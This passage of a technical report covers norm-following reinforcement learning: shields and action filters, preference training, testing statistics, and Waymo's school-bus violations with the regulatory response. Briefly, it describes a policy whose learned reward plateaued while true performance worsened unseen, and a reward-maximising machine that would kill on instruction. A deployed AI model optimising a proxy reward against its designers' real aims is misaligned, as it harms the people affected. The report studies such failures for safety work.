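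By construction, every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another unmarked state. So if the model is correct, a car that starts in an unmarked state never breaks the rule, however badly its policy was trained.

A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. A shield that did all the driving itself would also be correct, so designers want one that interferes as little as possible. Cano Córdoba proves that in games of this kind, a shield interferes least when it allows every action that preserves safety. Such a shield never overrides a policy that already obeys the rule.

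The proof doesn't extend to duties without a deadline. Suppose a robot must visit a patient at some point. Any shield that enforces this duty must eventually force the visit, and will then override a robot that would have gone on its own a minute later. Designers should therefore give such duties a deadline.

### When the model is wrong or no safe action remains

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. On a wet road, the car might slow by only 2.5 metres per second each second, but the shield would still let it hold its speed at 30 metres from the crossing. When it started braking at 15 metres, it would need 37.5 metres to stop and would enter the crossing at about 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

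Late observations cause a similar error. If the camera data are a second old, the shield's software can calculate how far the car has moved since then, but not where the pedestrian has gone. Cano Córdoba's solution allows only actions that are safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached, which makes the car more cautious.

Simulated tests can leave out these problems. In Yan and colleagues' highway simulations, for instance, the software reads the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator.

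Designers can use a probabilistic shield where absolute safety would stop a car from moving. The shield intervenes only when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Cano Córdoba built one for automated parking that accounts for the different walking speeds of adults, children and older people. But small risks add up. If a car takes a 0.1% risk of collision at each of 1,000 crossings, the chance of at least one collision is about 63%.

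Sometimes every action is unsafe. A car 10 metres from the crossing and travelling at 15 metres per second cannot avoid entering it. The car might be in this state because another driver has just forced it out of its lane. The guarantee doesn't cover this state, and a shield that returns an empty list of actions leaves the policy with nothing to choose from. Designers need to specify a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible to reduce the force of the impact.

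### Correcting a driving policy only where it is unsafe

Guan and Li (2026) tested a learned action filter in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*. They left an existing driving policy unchanged and trained a second network to correct the policy's planned path. Two more networks estimate whether the original policy can keep the car safe from its current state and, if not, whether a correction could return the car to a state where the policy can. The correction is applied only when the original policy looks unsafe and recovery looks possible.

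They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole policy. The test used 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car collided with something or left the drivable area.

| Policy | Still safe, of 1,464 originally safe | Repaired, of 244 originally unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,464 | 0 | 244 |
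| Selective correction | 1,451 | 117 | 140 |
| Full retraining | 871 | 111 | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure counts only the 117 repaired scenarios. Allowing for the 13 scenarios that became unsafe, the reduction is 43%. Retraining did far worse, tripling the number of unsafe scenarios. However, the policy was retrained only on scenarios where the original had failed, so the comparison mainly shows the risk of retraining on failures alone. Including ordinary driving might have preserved more of the policy's skill.

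Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe from any state where the original policy is safe or recovery is possible, provided that the system identifies those states exactly. In practice, networks estimate them, so the proof does not fully apply to the working software. With perfect estimates, the correction would have been almost entirely unnecessary in scenarios where the original policy was safe, but it switched on in 5.8% of them. When recovery looks impossible, the system leaves the correction on or off, as it was, and has no separate emergency manoeuvre.

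In one scenario, the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle pulled out from the side. Under the original policy, the car hit it. With three short corrections, the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and missed the other vehicle by 53 centimetres. The other vehicle followed a recorded path, so it could not react. A filter that checks only for collisions would let such a correction take the car through the red light.

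### Learning from what people do

Many norms are too vague to encode in a shield, so designers have systems learn from human behaviour instead. Imitation is the simplest method and needs no written rules, but the system also copies people's bad habits.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from recorded behaviour a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. A policy trained on that reward can act in situations missing from the records. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Drivers might slow down near a school because of the children or because of a speed camera. The records may not show which, and a wrong inference may go unnoticed until the car reaches a school without a camera.

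Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raise practical objections too. Records of people doing one particular task are expensive, tend to come from few people, and may show them doing it badly. Wu and Lin instead use records of people doing anything at all, on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time. Designers write a reward for the task, and the method adds a penalty or bonus H for each action:

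$$H=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if } p_{\text{policy}}>p_{\text{human}}\text{ and }p_{\text{human}}<\tau_n\\ +c_p D & \text{if } p_{\text{policy}}<p_{\text{human}}\text{ and }p_{\text{human}}>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two p terms are the probabilities that the policy and people would take the action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's choices differ from people's. c_n and c_p are weights. The threshold τ_n is low and τ_p is high, so the method reacts only to actions that people almost never or almost always take.

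Suppose τ_n is 5%, people drive past someone waiting at a crossing 2% of the time, and the policy does so 90% of the time. D is about 3.2, so with c_n at 10 the policy loses about 32 points for driving past. If people drove past 30% of the time, there would be no penalty, because the behaviour would no longer count as rare. In a city where only 3% of drivers give way, the method would penalise a car for giving way more than 3% of the time.

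Wu and Lin tested the method on a simulated robot that fetches milk from across a room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward covered only speed. The data on human behaviour came from a program that walked at random, avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones with 95% probability. With the extra reward term, the robot comforted more crying babies than this program did. The experiment shows that the method can learn a rule that researchers have put into the data, but not that records of real people contain the right rules.

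### Learning from what people prefer

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a rule for it. In preference training, raters see two outcomes and choose the better one. A reward model then learns a score R for each outcome so that the scores predict the choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If A scores one point higher than the alternative, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, they should choose it 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn high scores.

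Training a reward model on human preferences can turn a majority view into a fixed rule. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a robot to pass close to a wheelchair user to save time, and the 10% who object include all the raters who use wheelchairs. If the model scores options by log-odds, the close pass scores 2.2 points higher (the natural log of 90/10), and a policy that maximises the score will choose it every time.

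### The Ethical Decision Head study

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies preference training to collisions that braking can't prevent. Its system chooses whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right. Each of the 200 invented scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each path, and requires a single decision.

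The researchers labelled each scenario with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. Separately, two raters from a college population, with no training in ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. In the training reward, the resulting reward model had a weight of 0.7 and hand-written safety terms had a weight of 0.3.

After training on 160 scenarios, the policy matched the labels in 17 of the other 40 (42.5%). Over all 200 scenarios, the correct answer was "swerve left" in 100, "stay on course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40, so a program that always answered "swerve left" would score 50%. The study doesn't report the mix in the 40 test scenarios, but a random selection would usually contain between 17 and 23 left swerves, so the trained policy probably did no better than that program. The policy did not choose to swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios.

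When the researchers trained the policy on the hand-written reward alone, without human feedback, accuracy reached 90.3%. This suggests that the policy could learn the task and that the problem arose in the preference training. But 90.3% is the peak of a training curve, not a test score. It isn't a possible score on 40 scenarios, because 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the model "learned human ethics as humans practice it". Two raters can't support a claim about people in general. Even if both held the same view, it could be a minority view. If only 22% of a population held it, two people picked at random would both hold it 5% of the time. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the finding applies only to these two raters.

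The model may not have learned even these two people's ethics. The paper doesn't report how often the raters agreed, or how well the reward model predicted their choices on new pairs. One caption says the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, which conflicts with the claim that it learned them faithfully.

The proposed explanations don't fit the behaviour well either. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that people dislike causing harm by acting, but this should discourage swerving in both directions, and the policy still swerved right. Self-sacrifice is also a puzzling explanation. The labels count only pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians would usually match the labels.

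To test the claim, researchers would need comparisons from hundreds of varied people and evidence that those people reject left swerves that save lives. For now, the study is better evidence of a technical risk than of that claim. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the true measure kept getting worse, so a team that monitored only the learned reward would have missed the failure.

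### Whether rewards can represent moral reasons

Some researchers argue that better data can't solve the problem because rewards are the wrong way to represent morality. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) says that teaching ethics through rewards tends to favour consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong.

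Dargasz proposes a system that works with reasons. In the main example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and some may fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. The system has rules that connect facts with duties. If someone is in the water, the robot should rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should not push them off. When duties conflict, the system follows a learned order of priority.

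A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, gives feedback after the robot acts. If the robot ignored a drowning person, the judge names the reason it missed, and the system adds a rule based on that reason. A shield can then enforce a ban on pushing people, while reinforcement learning trains the robot to carry out a rescue.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use the philosophy of reasons to explain what a single number leaves out. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise still counted, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If the rescue scores 100 and the broken promise −5, the total of 95 doesn't show that you broke a promise. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that "it maximized the reward" does not justify a decision.

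Giving each value its own reward function keeps the values separate. Knoks and Slavkovik regard this as an improvement but object to ranking the values in a fixed order. A child's welfare matters more than keeping a promise when the child is drowning, but the promise may matter more when little is at stake for the child.

Defenders of rewards have good replies. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves call it sensible to treat moral aims as further goals with their own reward function. A reward can depend on the action as well as the outcome. For example, the Ethical Decision Head study includes an optional penalty of 100 for swerving into a pedestrian, however many people the swerve would save, which is not a consequentialist rule. A reward can also depend on the situation, so the weight given to a promise can vary.

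Rewards can produce any fixed pattern of behaviour. If designers give 1 point for the action a morally perfect robot would choose in each state and 0 for every other action, that robot's policy earns the highest return. But to write this reward, designers would already have to know the right action in every state, and the reward would record which actions are right but not why.

Rewards also handle uncertainty more naturally than rules do. If a robot estimates a 30% chance that a shape in the water is a person, it can compare the expected results of stopping and carrying on. A rule that applies when someone is in the water also needs a threshold for how sure the robot must be. Dargasz does not use expected outcomes to rank reasons, but leaves that to future work.

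Abel and colleagues made an early argument for using rewards. In their example, which Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, a machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It learns to ask first because asking has the highest expected reward. But if the answer is that killing is right, it kills them. Maximising a reward can therefore make a machine check what its designers want, but doesn't ensure that what they want is ethical.

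A reason-based system has the same limit. In Dargasz's prototype, the moral judge is a program that follows written rules, so the tests can show only that the robot learns rules someone had already written. Dargasz also suggests that pushing one person off the bridge to rescue another could be justifiable if the robot had learned that priority. Many people would disagree, but in a reason-based design they could see the priority and change it. The same priority would be hard to find in a neural network trained on rewards.

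The choice therefore depends on whether anyone will need to challenge individual decisions. If a hospital robot refuses a request, staff need to know which duty it was following. A reward is usually enough for matters of degree, such as how much room the robot leaves when passing someone.

### Combining the safeguards

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with social norms learned from human data. The rules act as a filter, so the system replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The policy may break social norms, but doing so lowers its "reputation", a score between 0 and 1. Proposing a forbidden action also lowers the score, and good behaviour gradually restores it. The system scales positive task rewards in proportion to this score.

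In one small example, a robot takes a short cut across a lawn, in violation of a social norm. It receives the full 100 points on reaching its goal if its reputation recovers in four steps, but only 26 if recovery takes five. So the recovery speed the designers choose can determine whether the short cut is worthwhile. A robot whose reputation is already zero also has less to lose from another violation.

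Varys and colleagues found that written rules alone produced unsocial behaviour, while learned norms alone could lead a policy to break safety rules. This supports using both, although the evidence comes from a grid world and a traffic simulation. The following steps apply the same idea more widely:

1. Sort the norms by how precisely they can be stated. Use a filter for clear prohibitions, per-group limits for harms that can't be eliminated, and human judgement for matters of degree such as passing distance.
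2. Train the policy with the filter in place, and penalise it for proposing forbidden actions. In Neufeld's Pac-Man tests, adding a filter to a finished policy ruined its play.
3. Never let learned preferences override a prohibition. If a prohibition turns out to need an exception, the people responsible should write it into the rule.
4. Specify what happens when no permitted action remains, and test it.
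5. Record how often the filter intervenes, separately for each group of people. If it intervenes mostly for wheelchair users, the policy has not learned to treat them safely and is relying on the filter.
6. Give the filter its own source of information where possible.

Safeguards that share a fault fail together. Suppose a self-driving car's policy proposes an unsafe action at one crossing in 1,000, and the action filter misses one unsafe action in 100. If the failures are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 100,000 crossings. But if half of the unsafe proposals occur because the camera system missed a pedestrian, and the filter relies on the same system, it will miss all of those. An unsafe action then gets through about once in 2,000 crossings.

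Without a reliable patient model, a hospital can't build a shield with a meaningful guarantee, but it can use a simpler filter that withholds any recommendation that clinicians have listed as dangerous. The training penalty that Festor and colleagues tried left most such recommendations in place, whereas a filter would withhold every one it recognised. A listed recommendation can be right for an unusual patient, so the filter should refer the case to a doctor instead of substituting its own dose.

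## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Filters, limits and human feedback can all fail, so a builder has to measure how often the finished system still breaks a rule. Even if a test finds no violations, the true rate may be above zero. How high it could plausibly be depends on the size of the test.

### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a car breaks a rule in a proportion p of its encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

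$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean encounters, a builder can therefore claim a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean encounters.

If a group makes up 5% of encounters, only 1,500 of those 30,000 involve that group, which is enough to show a rate below 1 in 500. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 for the group takes 600,000 encounters in all, unless testers deliberately include the group more often. The same problem applies to any fairness criterion that compares groups, because it requires an estimate for each one.

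A car is likely to pass only if its true violation rate is well below the claimed rate. A car with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. A longer test can allow one violation. The upper bound is then about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 encounters. The builder should fix the length of the test and the number of violations allowed before the test starts. If engineers change the software after a violation, the count starts again, because the earlier encounters tested a different version.

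The formula also fails when encounters resemble one another. If 30,000 encounters come from 300 bus stops, and the car's behaviour depends mainly on the layout of the stop, the test is closer to 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

For the rarest harms, road testing alone takes years. The US has about one road death per 80 million vehicle miles, so showing a lower rate takes about 240 million miles without a death. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace the test would take more than two years, and Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

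### Simulation, hard scenarios and staged release

Simulation makes it practical to test 600,000 encounters, but the upper bound then applies only to the simulated world. If every simulated bus has clean, bright lights, the result doesn't cover a bus with a dirty lamp. Testers can check a simulator by recreating violations that happened on the road, using the software version that committed them. If only four out of 20 known violations recur in the simulator, finding no violations in the next version is weak evidence that it will avoid them on the road.

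Testers find faults with fewer tests when they deliberately choose hard scenarios. Suppose a parked lorry partly hides the bus in 1 of every 200 encounters, and the car fails in 2% of those cases. This fault alone produces one violation per 10,000 encounters. Random testing would need about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of finding it, while testing only partly hidden buses would need about 150.

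A car's failure rate in hard scenarios differs from its failure rate on the road. To estimate the road rate, testers multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then add the results. They have to measure those frequencies on real roads, and the sum leaves out any type of scenario that nobody thought of.

Releasing new software to a few cars first limits the damage from an unexpected fault, but it may not reveal the fault quickly. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, and a new version of the software passes one bus in every 1,000 illegally. If 5% of the cars run the new version, they meet 100 buses a week and have about a 10% chance of committing a violation in the first week. It would take 30 weeks for that chance to reach 95%. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of relevant encounters rather than a fixed number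 of days. Engineers can gather evidence faster by running the new version on the other cars without letting it control them, then reviewing the cases where its decision differs from the old version's.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Atlanta's school district counted six cases of Waymo cars driving past these buses between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In one case, on 22 September, a car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of this incident, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

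Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses by 20 November. In one case, a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district described in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that change, the software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way. In terms of the earlier section on norms, the duty to let priority vehicles through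 was overriding the duty to stay stopped.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It was a formal report of a defect that Waymo believed it had already fixed, so no car had to go to a garage.

The fault explains only some of the violations. Waymo wrote that the behaviour first appeared with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but Atlanta's cases began in May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. A test that recreated only the fault in the filing could therefore have missed other causes.

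The Austin district counted five more violations after Waymo announced its software fix on 5 November, although some of those cars may not yet have had the update. In early December, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Even if each car had passed a bus every minute without a mistake, the 480 passes could only have shown a violation rate below about 1 in 160. Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the district's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The NTSB added another, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

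In the January violation, a remote assistant wrongly told a waiting car that the bus had no active signals. According to the NTSB, the car had been the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation in which assistants always answer correctly would not have revealed this failure. One remedy would be to prevent the car from proceeding while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

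On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Only about six of the Austin violations described here happened after that, so NHTSA appears to be counting a different set of incidents.

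Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement. The six or so violations in Austin after the update occurred over roughly 15 school weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the March violation and the query would have produced about eight more, and the chance of none would be below 1 in 1,000.

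However, a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. Waymo found the first event it linked to the fault through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The lack of citations also doesn't show that the November remedy worked, since later changes could have solved the problem. To determine whether the remedy worked, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met under each software version, and how many they passed.

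Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published a finding that attributes the violations to reinforcement learning. Waymo's filing describes wrong predictions and wrong priorities but doesn't explain how the software acquired them.

### Whether a good average excuses a repeated violation

Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company responded to questions about the investigation by citing its overall safety record. It says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than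 human drivers.

If these figures are right, a suspension could do harm. The district's request covered more than eight hours of each school day, and during those hours some passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers instead. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Waymo accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 violations that the district recorded that school year.

However, the injury record is a poor measure of this danger. Between 2014 and 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide, fewer than four a year, so 24 violations without an injury are weak evidence that the risk is low. An average can also improve while one group faces more danger, as in the earlier near-miss example, and here that group would be schoolchildren.

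Austin's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. It is fair to use this figure to criticize how long Waymo took to fix the problem, because one update can correct every car. The figure is less useful for comparing driving standards, because the fleet makes far more trips than any one person. Waymo received about 0.34% of the citations, so its cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.34% of encounters with stopped buses. Neither the district nor Waymo has published that share.

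The strongest objection to Waymo's argument is that its cars could stop for every school bus and still have fewer crashes elsewhere. A better average safety record is a reason not to take the whole fleet off the road, but it doesn't excuse a violation that engineers can fix or that the company can avoid by temporarily restricting where and when the cars drive.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel both safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A low injury rate would help a manufacturer meet only the safety requirement.

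### Reward Reports and the change log

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues designed Reward Reports for systems whose behaviour changes as engineers retrain them or as people respond to them. A report covers the reward's aims, the people it may affect, how those people can complain, and how the designers measure success. It also records the tests, the known ways the system can fail, and the events that should prompt a review.

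The change log is the part that matters most after release. An entry for the August change at Waymo might have contained:

- the software version, the date and the person who approved it
- the change itself, in this case a new method for predicting other road users' behaviour
- every feature that uses those predictions, including the one that avoids blocking priority vehicles
- the tests that engineers repeated because of the change, with results for each type of encounter
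- the result that would show the change had done harm, such as more cars moving off before a stop arm retracts

Such an entry would have given testers a reason to test encounters with buses again, even though nobody had changed the rules for buses. A learned policy needs the same care when its reward weights, training data or simulator change, because any of these changes can alter behaviour that seems unrelated.

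A company can describe its aims vaguely in a Reward Report or leave out an embarrassing test, so a buyer should compare a sample of the report's entries with the software and logs.

### What to record after release

A list of violations isn't enough to calculate a rate. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator therefore asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, as well as for details of each incident. The request is a useful model for other systems too. For each incident, a builder should keep:

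1. The time, place and exact software version.
2. Video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it ends.
3. The car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements, matched to the video.
4. Any request for remote help, the answer and the time of each.
5. The builder's explanation of the decision, and any restriction or software change that followed.

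NHTSA's list doesn't cover who was affected. Where the law allows, a builder should also record whether the people affected belong to a relevant group, such as wheelchair users or children. It should also record every intervention by an action filter. Near misses and late interventions are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a worsening policy sooner.

For a treatment policy, the hospital should record the patient information the system received, its recommendation, the doctor's decision and the outcome. It should also check for changes in the data. If a new laboratory machine reports lactate in different units, the policy could recommend the wrong dose even though nobody has changed the software. A hospital that tracked only outcomes would notice such problems late, and comparing outcomes with past records raises the same confounding problem as off-policy evaluation.

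### What should trigger a rollback

The team should agree on the triggers before release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad week. The fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses a week would average one violation every five weeks if it were exactly at its limit of one per 10,000 encounters. The table compares two possible triggers.

| Violations in one week that trigger a rollback | Chance of a false alarm in 50 weeks at the limit | Average time to detect a rate ten times the limit |
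|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 1.7 weeks |
| 3 | 6% | 3.1 weeks |

The stricter trigger would probably cause an unnecessary rollback during the year, but it would detect a serious deterioration sooner. A few days of reduced service may be acceptable when the possible harm is a child's death. For the most dangerous events, such as driving past a child who is crossing, one confirmed case should be enough to trigger a rollback. Smaller groups need separate triggers because violations involving them barely affect the fleet's total.

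Going back to the previous version helps only if that version is safer. It might have the same fault or lack an important fix. The alternative is to restrict where or when the system operates. In 2026, Waymo limited freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo also tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy, according to another NHTSA acknowledgement letter (2026).

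Waymo kept its service running while it developed the update for the school bus fault. The first event it linked to the fault happened on 22 September, and the update reached the last affected car eight weeks later. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, operating at the times when the school district had asked it to. A builder should name in advance the person who can order such a restriction, and should rehearse carrying it out.

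In a hospital, the fallback is usually for doctors to decide without the system's advice. Triggers could include a dangerous recommendation that the filter missed, a sudden rise in missing data, or doctors rejecting the advice much more often.

### Legal duties for vehicles

In the US, NHTSA doesn't approve a driving system before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and they must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one exists. They must also answer NHTSA's information requests. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA warned of penalties for failing to respond of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

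A federal order also requires companies to report certain crashes. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, for example, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a crash report, so regulators may learn of such violations only from schools, the police, the media or the company. States add their own rules. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to makers of driverless cars.

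The EU requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before release. Under rules adopted in 2022, the manufacturer must show the approval authority how it manages safety and must report safety problems that occur in service. The duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act are meant to guide future vehicle legislation and do not apply directly to these vehicles.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will make an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, and regulators will be able to impose fines or suspend the authorisation. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

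### Legal duties for medical software

In the US, a program that advises doctors generally counts as a medical device unless it meets several conditions, one of which is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That condition may be hard to meet for a policy that uses a neural network to calculate a dose. If the program is a device, its maker usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must then report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days.

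Retraining a policy can require a new FDA submission. A maker can avoid this for some updates by getting advance approval for a plan that states which changes it will make and how it will test them. The plan suits a policy that the maker retrains occasionally on new records, but it doesn't permit changes outside the agreed limits.

In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions falls under the Medical Device Regulation. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software normally belongs to the highest risk class, and an independent body must assess it before release. Makers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 days for a death. The AI Act's additional duties for high-risk medical devices, including logging and human oversight, are due to apply from August 2028. Great Britain has had similar reporting deadlines since June 2025, when stricter monitoring rules for medical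 devices took effect.
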